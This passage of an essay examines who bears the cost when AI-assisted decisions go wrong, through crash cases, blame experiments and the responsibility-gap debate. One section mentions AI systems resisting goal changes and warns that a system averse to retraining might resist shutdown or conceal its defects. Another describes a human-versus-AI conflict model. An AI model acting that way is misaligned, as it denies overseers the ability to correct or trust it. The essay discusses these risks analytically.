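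Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charge. It settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona.

The lawyers disagreed about what Vasquez had been doing. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, and the authorities said she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone showing a messaging program that Uber's employees used. They also blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee.

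Marc Green, who writes on human factors, finds it inexplicable that the NTSB named Uber's safety driver as the probable cause. The car had completed the test route 72 times without incident, which in his view made a loss of vigilance inevitable. That explains why a driver watching the road might react late, but it is a weaker excuse for watching television, if she did that. Still, Uber could expect some bored drivers to pick up their phones, and it could have put someone beside them.

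Vasquez is therefore only partly a moral crumple zone. She could brake, so she had more control than the insurer's reviewer has over most of the 10,000 claims. The investigation also found fault with the technology. Elish's description fits the criminal process best, because prosecutors charged only the person with the least say over how the tests worked.

### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

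Like Vasquez, McGee had looked away from the road while a machine drove. This time the victims also sued the carmaker. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible, according to a Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make drivers inattentive. McGee had already settled with the victims, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

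Tesla argued that it should not be held responsible for a distracted driver. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected its request to overturn the verdict, and the company appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lists the case as pending, filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to vacate the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The cut would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. They argue that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation.

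A hypothetical example shows why the punitive damages matter. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 a car and prevents $90 of expected harm. A maker that pays a third of the damages saves only $30 by fitting the safeguard, so it won't fit it. If every such case also brought punitive damages in the same proportion as the Miami verdict, the safeguard would save the maker about $170 a car. Under the attorneys general's limit it would save $120, still more than the $40 it costs. In practice, many victims never sue and juries seldom award punitive damages, so the maker saves much less than either figure.

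Settlements also limit what the public learns. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The family receives something, but no jury will hear how Musk marketed the system. Liability can thus compensate victims without making the company answer for its conduct. Companies, unlike reviewers, can also try to change the law itself. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems failed in committee in March 2026, but legislators may bring it back.

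In these cases the companies paid money and the individuals faced prosecution. Besides charging Vasquez, prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after a 2019 crash in California that killed two people, and police arrested the Tesla driver who killed a motorcyclist in 2024. A few prominent cases can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that Benavides moved part of the financial cost to the manufacturer and that drivers still risk prison.

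### How observers divide blame

In an early study of cars with shared control, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge crashes in which a human and a machine could each have acted. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine.

A mock-jury study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a reviewer's position more directly. Participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan, and they sided with the patient more readily if an AI system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. A correct AI output can thus become evidence against the person who overrules it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept the AI's findings even when she doubts them, just as the claims reviewer is safer if she agrees with the model.

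The newest experiments concern office work. For *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,800 people online for four studies. The researchers described a harmful mistake made by a two-member team that processed bank loans. In some versions both members were human, and in others one was an AI system. Participants rated one human member's responsibility from 0 to 100, either as onlookers or while imagining themselves in the job.

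| Mistake and point of view | Participants in the study | Human paired with a colleague | Human paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, oneself | 302 | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified client finances, onlooker | 602 (with the row below) | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers, onlooker | 602 (with the row above) | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans that clients could not repay, oneself | 296 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
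| Discrimination, onlooker | 601 (with the row below) | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Discrimination, oneself | 601 (with the row above) | 45.3 | 55.6 |

Pairing the human with an AI raised her share by 7 to 13 points, even when participants were rating themselves, although people usually try to shift blame elsewhere. The severity of the mistake made no significant difference. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague, and in the second study this belief statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect.

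That reasoning has some merit, because if two parties share a failure and one could only follow its instructions, the other looks more responsible. It becomes unfair when the human was no freer to act than the machine. Participants weren't told who could have prevented the mistake, so the experiments don't show that people blame humans they know to be powerless. Nyilasy and colleagues cite research in which observers blame people less for acting under orders. A jury that learned that the reviewer had a minute per claim might well be lenient, which is a reason to make the insurer disclose it.

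The sliders also let participants assign responsibility only to the two members of the team, not to the bank that set up the process or the company that built the AI. The Miami jury, by contrast, could assign responsibility to the manufacturer and gave it a third.

### How it feels from inside

The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* tested whether people feel less responsible when an AI system takes away their choices. Each of the 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action for each. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience a failure. They then rated their own responsibility.

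Only participants with a single available action felt less responsible. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The group with one action also decided faster and more accurately, but their accuracy was nearly guaranteed. The AI never removed the right answer in the scored rounds, so they could go wrong only by rejecting their one option or running out of time. Reducing the choices from six to four or two did not detectably improve accuracy.

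An organisation that wants both safe decisions and a person who feels responsible for them therefore faces a conflict, at least when its AI is this reliable. It might be tempted to resolve the conflict dishonestly by adding a useless second button, since two options were enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. *Don't blame me* warns against such pseudo-choices. All participants could already reject every available action, but doing so could not save the drone, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. The insurer's reviewer has buttons for "approve" and "reject", so she may feel fully responsible for a decision she has had no time to make. The participants were novices who flew no real drones and risked nothing, so the experiment can't show how professionals feel after a real crash.

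Interviews with people who use such systems at work provide better evidence on that. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, spoke to 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management or in jobs that an AI system scheduled. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at work, where participants showed how they used the system. Lee and colleagues distinguish three roles for AI:

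- As an assistant, it advises a doctor who makes the decision and answers for it.
- As an arbiter, it approves or refuses a loan, and a bank employee explains the result to the customer.
- As a manager, it assigns shifts or recommends a course of action that employees are expected to follow.

The bank employees came closest to being moral crumple zones. One described customers who had just been refused a loan: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had two customers in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologise. Branch managers knew of bankruptcies that followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, and they thought the system had failed to account for these causes. They had few ways to enter such facts or change the result.

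Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry: workers still answer for outcomes that the AI now decides. In the interviews, bank employees mainly describe losing dignity and becoming less useful to customers. None of those quoted describes paying damages or losing a job over a refusal. They are answerable, in the sense used for the insurer's reviewer, but don't know enough to give a real answer.

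People in the managerial role face a different kind of pressure. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". He had some authority, but using it exposed him to questions he would not face if he followed the system. Fast-food workers had less authority and sometimes ignored their automated schedule until someone came to check.

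The healthcare workers wanted something different. A radiologist who kept the final say asked to be warned when a scan was of a type the AI handled badly. The warnings would help him make his own decision, whereas the bank employees wanted reasons for a decision they didn't control. The study had few participants and each role appeared in only one sector, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the AI's role and how much from working in a hospital or a bank. Lee and colleagues also interviewed none of the customers.

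### The person with the most to lose

Customers usually lose more than the employees who deal with them. In the earlier example of wrongly denied $5,000 claims, the insurer loses $500 per denial on average, and the claimants bear the other $4,500. The reviewer typically loses nothing. If exposure to consequences qualifies someone as the human in the decision chain, the claimant qualifies best. The same standard would make Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed in Tempe, the most suitable overseer of the car that hit her, even though she had no control over it.

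Nobody who defends the exposure account means to include the decision subject, but excluding her takes some care. Counting only losses that fall on people because of the part they played isn't enough, since decision subjects can play a part too. A claimant does so when she fills in the form, and her handwriting may be why the model misread it. The NTSB listed Herzberg's choice to cross outside a crosswalk among the factors contributing to the crash that killed her.

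The account needs at least three additions:

1. The exposed person must have authority over somebody else's case, including the power to change the outcome. This excludes the claimant and the pedestrian. It also excludes the bank employee who can only pass on a refusal.
2. Her loss must follow from a judgement about how she used that authority. A driver who dies when the brakes fail has lost everything, but nobody has held him to account.
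3. The decision subject must be able to start that judgement, in person or through a regulator or court. Otherwise the reviewer may answer to auditors for overpaying and to no one for wrong denials.

The first addition comes from the control account, but that account concentrates on the reviewer and overlooks the people affected by decisions. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the professional who uses the system. A judge or doctor may exercise sound judgement with an AI system's help, but Ji asks whether the person affected by the decision can still understand, question and reshape it.

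Ji's main subject, the illusion of opting, is broader than insurance. "Opting", a term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, means confronting a choice that will transform one's life and can't easily be reversed. The illusion arises when an AI system presents someone with what looks like such a choice while weakening their ability to make it. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot praised his poems and invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance. He prepared carefully for a meeting with an agent who did not exist. Later he had to travel across the country to the company's office in Hangzhou, with more than five hundred printed pages of the conversation, to find someone who might explain what had happened and take responsibility for it.

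A claimant can face a smaller version of the same illusion. Suppose the insurer writes that she can accept the denial, send more documents or appeal, but doesn't tell her which fact the model got wrong. She then has little basis for choosing. Ji expects people with little money, few advisers and no room for error to suffer most from this. They are also likely to be the ones who give up, so appeals may correct errors mainly for people who could have coped with them.

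Ji also wants institutions to make up for the options that a bad decision closed off, a remedy Ji calls counterfactual reparation. If a patient postpones surgery for a year because her insurer wrongly denied coverage, paying the original bill doesn't give her back the year. The insurer might also owe her faster treatment, or help with the job she lost in the meantime. The argument is philosophical and has no data on how often such losses occur, and courts would struggle to establish what would have happened otherwise. But the insurer's accounts do leave out this loss, since they record the late payment as if it had corrected the error.

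The claimant knows whether her wrist was broken, and she has a stronger motive than anyone else to point out the mistake. The insurer could use that knowledge by telling her what the model relied on and, if she objects, sending the file to someone with time to read it. She isn't a suitable judge of her own claim, though, because she has a reason to want payment even if the policy doesn't cover her.

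### The case for naming one person

Spreading responsibility over everyone who contributed to a decision has a drawback too, since each of them can blame the others. A named person is easier to find, question and punish. Someone who expects to be blamed may also demand better tools, or refuse to sign until she gets them.

According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group advises organisations to name a human accountable for every decision. It also advises them to govern the whole system, including its developers, but naming someone is much quicker. SmarterArticles worries that organisations will name the nearest employee. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because nobody can hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice. But she objects that "human error" nearly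 always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's.

The cases support the claim that a named person is easy to find. Police could identify Vasquez at once, and McGee was at the wheel of his own car. Finding McGee didn't stop the victims from suing Tesla too, but they waited more than six years after the crash for a verdict, which shows how much harder it is to establish a company's share of the blame.

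Questioning a named person helps only if that person knows the answer. The bank employees sat across the desk from the customers but could not say why the system had refused them. Punishment achieved little more in the Tempe case. Prosecutors took five years to obtain a sentence of probation, which could not have put a second employee in the car or changed how Uber assessed risk. The public learned about those failures from accident investigators, who did not need to convict anyone.

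Aviation best supports the claim about better tools. The pilot in command carries final responsibility, and Elish acknowledges that flying has become much safer with automation. Pilots also have real authority and travel in the aircraft. The safety record does not show how much of the improvement comes from making pilots responsible and how much from investigation, training and better machines.

The interviews give the claim less support. Bank employees wanted explanations and a way to record exceptions, but nothing suggests that answering to customers had got them either one. SmarterArticles cites a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology in which the duty to explain AI decisions tended instead to become pressure to accept the AI's answer when employees could no longer learn from the people they explained decisions to.

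A named person therefore helps most if she has the authority to fix what went wrong. At the insurer, that is the claims director, who decides what the model handles and how long each review may take. She is as easy to name as the reviewer, and if she is blamed for allowing only a minute per claim, she can change the limit. The reviewer could still answer for what she did in the time she had, such as approving a denial when the screen showed an obvious mismatch. The director will say that she never saw the file. To counter this, the insurer would need a record of who set the pace of review, who warned that it was too fast and what the director did in response.

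## Why machines do not bear the cost: structural and moral explanations

When the insurer wrongly denies the claim for a broken wrist, the reviewer may lose her bonus, the claims director may lose her job, and the insurer may have to pay damages. The model that recommended the denial keeps processing claims. If the insurer scraps the model, the insurer bears the cost.

A bad decision can leave a person in the decision chain worse off but not, on the usual view, an AI system. People often confuse two explanations for this difference. The structural explanation is that AI systems have no assets, legal standing, career or lasting identity, so a sanction has nothing to act on. The moral explanation is that an AI system is not a fitting target of blame or punishment, whatever it owns.

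DeBardeleben gives a structural explanation, which is that AI systems have no career or professional standing to protect. He takes no position on whether they are conscious because his explanation does not depend on it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) combines structural and moral explanations. It attributes the force of punishment both to people's interests and relationships and to the suffering that losing them can cause. The difference matters because a parliament could give an AI system a bank account but not the ability to suffer.

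### What a sanction acts on

Lacking a body can't explain why AI systems escape sanctions, because courts routinely sanction companies, which have no bodies or feelings. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), sanctions change people's conduct through their bodies, assets and feelings, and an AI agent has none of these in the conventional sense. An insurer, by contrast, owns money that a court can order it to pay, and it remains the same insurer after its whole staff has changed.

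Owning assets isn't enough for a loss to influence decisions, though. The decision-maker must also have some reason to avoid the loss. A fine changes what the insurer does because its shareholders want dividends and its managers want to keep their jobs, but the model contains no such people.

A sanction also has to fall on the right system. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that punishing a whole model would also affect "innocent" instances of it, and that if a court punished one agent's registered identity, someone could create another and commit the same crime. The insurer may run hundreds of copies of its model and replace them all in March. If a pattern of wrong denials emerges in September, the version that made them no longer handles claims.

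Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the problem of deterring AI systems with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the authorities have to punish both, or Anna will confess to everything and hand her savings to Betty. The law therefore has to know which AI systems share goals before it can deter any of them. This is much harder than telling twins apart, because AI copies can split, merge and vanish.

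### Retraining and shutdown

Suppose the insurer's engineers find that the model misreads handwritten notes, and they retrain it. DeBardeleben calls this engineering feedback rather than a sanction, even though it happens to the model as a result of its error. On his account, a sanction works by putting a person's own prospects at risk, while an update only alters a product. The insurer would also replace a faultless model if a cheaper one came along, and nobody would call that a punishment. Moreover, the threat of dismissal can make a reviewer careful before she has made any mistake, but the prospect of retraining did not make the model read more carefully.

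In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that people can hold AI to account by imposing sanctions and correcting bad patterns of behaviour, much as they do with one another. Sileno and Zurek note in *Between Hammer and Terminator* (2023) that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and penalties, imitates pain and pleasure in a very simplified form. If accountability is only meant to improve behaviour, retraining may be enough. An adviser interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) doubted that punishing a machine makes sense if nobody can rehabilitate it. But engineers can change a model more thoroughly than a prison can change an offender, although retraining imposes no loss on the system itself.

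Some future AI systems might be averse to retraining, at least in the sense of acting to prevent it, and the threat of retraining could then influence them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. But DeBardeleben warns that a system with this aversion might also resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority, so giving a system something to fear could make it harder to control.

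### Matthias's responsibility gap

The moral explanation draws on a debate that began with Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
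3. A machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control everything it does.
4. For some of what such machines do, it is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The lift had to make some mistakes because it learned by trial and error.

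Matthias considers having a human expert verify a machine's diagnoses and take responsibility for them. He rejects this for a system that detects lung cancer, because the system is meant for places that have no such expert. The insurer has a reviewer, but having her assess every claim properly would also defeat the purpose of the model.

The argument explains why people might escape responsibility, but not why the machine does. It also doesn't imply that victims must go uncompensated. Matthias says that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

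### Sparrow on punishment and suffering

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He considers three candidates, including the programmers and the commanding officer. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict or control its choices. The commanding officer accepts the risk of sending it into battle, as with artillery that may miss. But Sparrow thinks that if the weapon really chooses its own targets, it eventually becomes unfair to blame the officer for a choice the officer did not control.

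That leaves the machine, which he rules out as follows:

1. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment.
2. Nothing counts as punishment unless its target can suffer from it.
3. The suffering must matter morally in the way that human suffering does. If the machine turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.
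4. No machine that exists or that anyone is designing can suffer in this way.
5. No such machine can be morally responsible for what it does.

Sparrow imagines paying a robot wages and docking them, confining it, giving it electric shocks and finally destroying it. These measures might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he doesn't think they amount to punishment. This separates his view from the structural explanation, since a robot with wages has something to lose. His fourth premise dates from 2007, but better performance alone would not overturn it, since he says even a machine with tactical knowledge far beyond any human's would fail the test.

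The second premise depends on what punishment is for. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls the problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. If punishment exists to prevent harm, a penalty that reliably changed a machine's conduct might be enough, even if the machine did not suffer. Corporate fines raise a related difficulty: either they are not punishment, or something that cannot suffer can be punished, or they count as punishment only because they hurt people connected with the company. Sparrow could accept the last answer, but he would still need to find a person it would be fair to hurt when a machine went wrong.

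### Danaher's retribution gap

The legal philosopher John Danaher makes a narrower argument in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). It concerns the desire to see a wrongdoer suffer a deserved penalty, and it goes roughly like this:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment for it, and many philosophers think they are right to do so.
2. As robots become more common, they will cause more such harm.
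3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or those who make and use them.
4. Often neither will deserve it.
5. There will then be a gap between the demand for retribution and the people or things that deserve it.

Compensation does not close this gap. Suppose the insurer's model wrongly denies coverage for an operation, the patient dies, and the insurer pays her family everything the law requires. The family may still want someone to suffer for it, but perhaps nobody deserves to if the engineers and the director took every reasonable precaution.

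The first premise combines a claim about what people want with a claim about what is right. A reader who rejects retribution will accept only the claim about what people want, and may conclude that people should learn to want something else. Danaher's worry about scapegoats applies either way, because people who want somebody to blame may pick whoever is nearest, as in Elish's moral crumple zones, even if that person doesn't deserve it.

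### Those who deny the gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for people who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed and "deflationists" for people who think it is no real problem. Deflationists disagree about where the argument fails.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and can be responsible because they are in command, even if they don't direct each of its actions. Similarly, the claims director at the insurer can decide whether the model handles wrist claims, even though she doesn't choose which ones it denies.

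*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) accepts the lack of control but denies that it rules out responsibility. If a driver with epilepsy knows that he may have a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during one, he is responsible even though he couldn't control the car at that moment, because he knew about the risk and chose to take it. The same goes for a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon knowing that it may kill civilians. The chapter's conditions for responsibility are that the person helped cause the harm, made a considered decision, and foresaw or should have foreseen that kind of harm. It concedes that a responsibility gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

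This reply covers most of the insurer's cases. If its director knows that the model gets 1% of claims wrong, she can't call a wrong denial unforeseeable just because she couldn't have said which claim it would be. The reply doesn't cover a kind of fault that no test could reveal. The epilepsy case also leaves open how much blame the director deserves. A driver who ignored his doctor seems much more blameworthy than a director who tested the model carefully and launched it because it made fewer mistakes than her staff. She may be responsible for taking the risk without deserving much blame for the result, which would disappoint people who want retribution.

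The chapter then argues that a gap would not be so bad. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent a repeat, and a programmer can sometimes do that by fixing the system. Another is to affirm the victim's dignity, which a community can also do in other ways, such as by holding a funeral. The funeral example does not fit a living person whose insurance claim was wrongly denied. She may want the insurer to explain the decision and admit that it wronged her, but a representative could do both without being punished.

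*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" that people see only because they attribute partial agency to systems that have none. It concludes that since the system can bear no responsibility, all of it falls on designers, deployers and operators. This doesn't follow, because a storm can bear no responsibility either, and nobody infers that the weather forecaster must bear it. Whether the people involved are responsible depends on what they knew and could do, which is the question Matthias and Sparrow raised.

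This dispute is mostly about people. Of these critics, only Tigard suggests that ordinary AI systems are already fit to be held accountable. The others can deny the gap and still accept that machines face no consequences.

### Testing the explanations one change at a time

The structural and moral explanations predict different results if an AI system acquires some of what it lacks. A loss can do three separate things: provide money for the victim, change the decision-maker's conduct, and count as deserved punishment.

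| System | Can the victim collect from it? | Can the prospect of loss change its conduct? | Can it deserve punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's present model | No | No | No |
| The same model with a posted bond | Yes, up to the value of the bond | No, but it can change the conduct of whoever posted the bond | No |
| An agent with property, a lasting identity and goals that need money | Yes, up to what it owns | Yes, if it expects to be caught | Not on Sparrow's view |
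| A system that can suffer but owns nothing | No | Perhaps, if it can foresee the suffering and connect it with what it does | Perhaps, if it also understands right and wrong |

#### A bond

Suppose a regulator requires the insurer to post a $1 million bond for its model, and 50 of the model's 100 monthly errors are wrongly denied claims of $5,000 each. If one claimant in ten successfully challenges the denial, the bond pays out $25,000 a month and lasts 40 months. If every claimant did, it would last four months. The bond makes payment more certain, but it doesn't help claimants who never discover the error.

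The model makes the same recommendations when its bond is about to run out as it did when the insurer posted it. Any extra care comes from the insurer, which wants its money back. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws a parallel with a very old practice in maritime law, under which the authorities can arrest a ship and a claimant can sue the ship itself. Although the ship cannot feel the loss, the arrest is effective because it gives creditors something to hold and, usually, because an owner wants the ship back. The paper proposes a similar legal status for AI agents whose owners are dead or impossible to identify. Seizing those agents' assets could still pay victims, but it might not deter anyone.

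#### Property and legal capacity

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems with human-level abilities make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. They aim to prevent a catastrophic conflict between people and AI systems that pursue their own goals, not to compensate people for wrong decisions, but they also explain in detail the structural reasons why sanctions fail.

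In the basic model, humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Only the order of these payoffs matters. Threatening the AI with a legal penalty doesn't change the outcome, because the AI already expects humans to shut it down or reprogram it if they can.

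Rights to make contracts and own property change this because an AI that can trade has future earnings to protect. Courts could then fine it in proportion to its offence, or bar it from certain kinds of business, as they bar a dishonest lawyer from practice. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private. They admit that property could make some systems more dangerous by helping them gain power, though they expect the rights to reduce the overall risk.

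Arbel and colleagues turn the idea into a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people own and AI systems run. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the company and its human owners. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the systems running an A-corp would try not to lose them in a lawsuit. They would also have reason to share control only with systems with the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. If this worked, it would solve the problem of the twins without anyone having to decide in advance where one AI ends and another begins.

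Bearing a loss does not require consciousness, but it does require goals that the loss would frustrate. The insurer's model sorts claims and has no plans for the future. Giving it a bank account would only set aside money for compensation, as posting a bond does.

Even an agent with goals may not respond to sanctions as expected. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Anchor was instructed in its profile to create conflict, and it reasoned that being reported meant more conflict, so it didn't treat a report as something to avoid. Across that study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Because one agent received nearly all the sanctions, this is poor evidence about AI agents in general. Arbel and colleagues, by contrast,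 have built an interactive simulation to show language models adjusting their behaviour as legal payoffs change. The two results are compatible if deterrence depends on what an agent is trying to achieve, which its developer or operator largely chooses.

Property therefore removes the first part of the asymmetry for any system and the second part for systems with suitable goals, but on Sparrow's view it does not remove the third. An A-corp could compensate a family for a fatal denial, and might be more careful next time, but the family would have no more reason than before to think that the guilty party had suffered.

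#### Suffering without property

Suppose the insurer's model can suffer but has no money, contracts or legal standing. The claimant is no better off, because the model's suffering doesn't help her pay for surgery. The insurer's liability matters to her as much as before.

If a machine could suffer, blaming it might become appropriate, but the ability to suffer would not be enough. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that dogs feel pain, yet nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. The machine would also need to understand what it was doing and be able to choose otherwise. The chapter does not predict that machines will feel pain, but it warns against ruling it out. In its thought experiment, a scientist replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, after which it may no longer seem absurd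 to say that a robot could feel pain.

If a system did meet all the conditions, people would have obligations to it too. Sparrow notes that this creates a paradox for armies, which wanted robots to fight without risking soldiers' lives. Robots that could deserve punishment would be moral persons, so their deaths would matter as much as soldiers' deaths. In the insurer's case, punishing every copy of a model for one copy's mistake might be unjust to the other copies, not merely pointless. Retiring a model could also become morally serious, although *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that pausing one need not violate a right to continued existence.

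An insurer that wanted a machine to take the blame would therefore have to create something that it could wrong.

### Would legal personality shield firms?

Critics of legal personality for AI fear that companies would use it to avoid liability for their own decisions. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) trace part of the problem to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for systems that operate without a prompt at each step, while philosophers following Kant use it for beings that can give themselves moral law. When a company blames a failure on a system's autonomy, it draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and approved its use. Medsker and Virmani are criticising the language, but legal personality could let companies use the same excuse as a defence in court.

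Suppose the insurer sets up an A-corp with $500,000 to decide its claims, and a fault causes the A-corp to wrongly deny $30 million in claims. The insurer keeps the savings, and if the claimants can sue only the A-corp, they recover less than two cents on the dollar. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that the insurer would have deliberately created a defendant that can't pay.

Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, every A-corp would have identifiable human owners, who could be responsible if they could reasonably have averted the harm. This would give claimants some protection, but they would have to prove what the owners could have done. At present, the insurer must pay a valid claim whether or not it could have prevented the mistake. Legal personality would be much safer for claimants if the A-corp's liability were added to the insurer's instead of replacing it.

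Other scholars reject the idea more broadly. Arbel and colleagues cite Lynn LoPucki, who has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime, and Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who want responsibility to stay with people and the firms that deploy AI agents. Arbel and colleagues reply that holding only the principal liable would be perverse. If a shop employee murders several people, the law may sometimes hold the employer liable, but it also needs to be able to punish the employee, who could have prevented the crime most easily.

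The disagreement is over whether AI systems make decisions of their own. Medsker and Virmani say that apparent machine decisions always result from objectives and limits that people chose. Arbel and colleagues answer that no one knows or shares an agent's exact goals, which emerge from training data, rewards, instructions and circumstances. Both descriptions can be accurate, because people can choose the conditions without foreseeing the result. The insurer is still responsible for the conditions it chose, even if the agent added something unexpected.

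Matthias has come to emphasise corporate power. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. If he is right, creating new legal persons would be a poor first step, because such companies would own them.

### What each explanation means for the human's role

If the asymmetry is structural, a person bears the loss only because current institutions provide no other way to make a loss effective. Legislators could change that with bonds, compulsory insurance or A-corps, which would weaken the argument for employing the insurer's reviewer as someone exposed to consequences. That argument is already weak where the insurer can pay claimants and has enough reason to fear having to pay them.

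If the asymmetry is moral, no statute can remove it, because declaring a model guilty wouldn't make it deserve blame or punishment. Only people could properly be blamed until someone built a system that could understand what it had done and suffer for it. That might never happen, and such a system might be hard to recognise.

The tests suggest that the structural and moral explanations account for different things. The structural explanation shows why a victim can't collect damages from a model and partly why the model isn't deterred. The moral explanation shows why punishing the model would be empty. So the argument that "the machine has nothing to lose" doesn't by itself justify keeping a person in the decision chain. Anyone making that argument still has to say whether the person is there to pay compensation, to be careful or to deserve blame.

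### Must the one who bears the cost also decide?

According to the sentence attributed to IBM, a computer must not decide because it cannot be accountable. That conclusion needs a further premise, which neither the structural nor the moral explanation provides.

Sileno and Zurek show that taking an action, justifying it and being liable for it can fall to different parties. In a company, for example, an employee may act, auditors check that the company's processes comply with the rules, accountants keep the records, and the company is liable. Sileno and Zurek add that liability can guide behaviour only if blame can somehow affect the liable party. The liable party doesn't have to be the one that acted, but it must be able to influence the one that did.

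Under the structural explanation, the insurer can bear the cost when a model denies a claim, and that cost can encourage care as long as the insurer controls how the model is used. The insurer doesn't need a person to approve each claim.

The moral explanation comes closer to requiring a human decision, because people usually deserve blame only if they had some control and knowledge. To deserve blame for a particular denial, the reviewer must have had a real part in it. This rules out hiring someone to take the blame for decisions she can't influence. But it doesn't show that someone must be to blame for every denial. A careful insurer could make an honest mistake, pay for it and apologise, without anyone deserving punishment.

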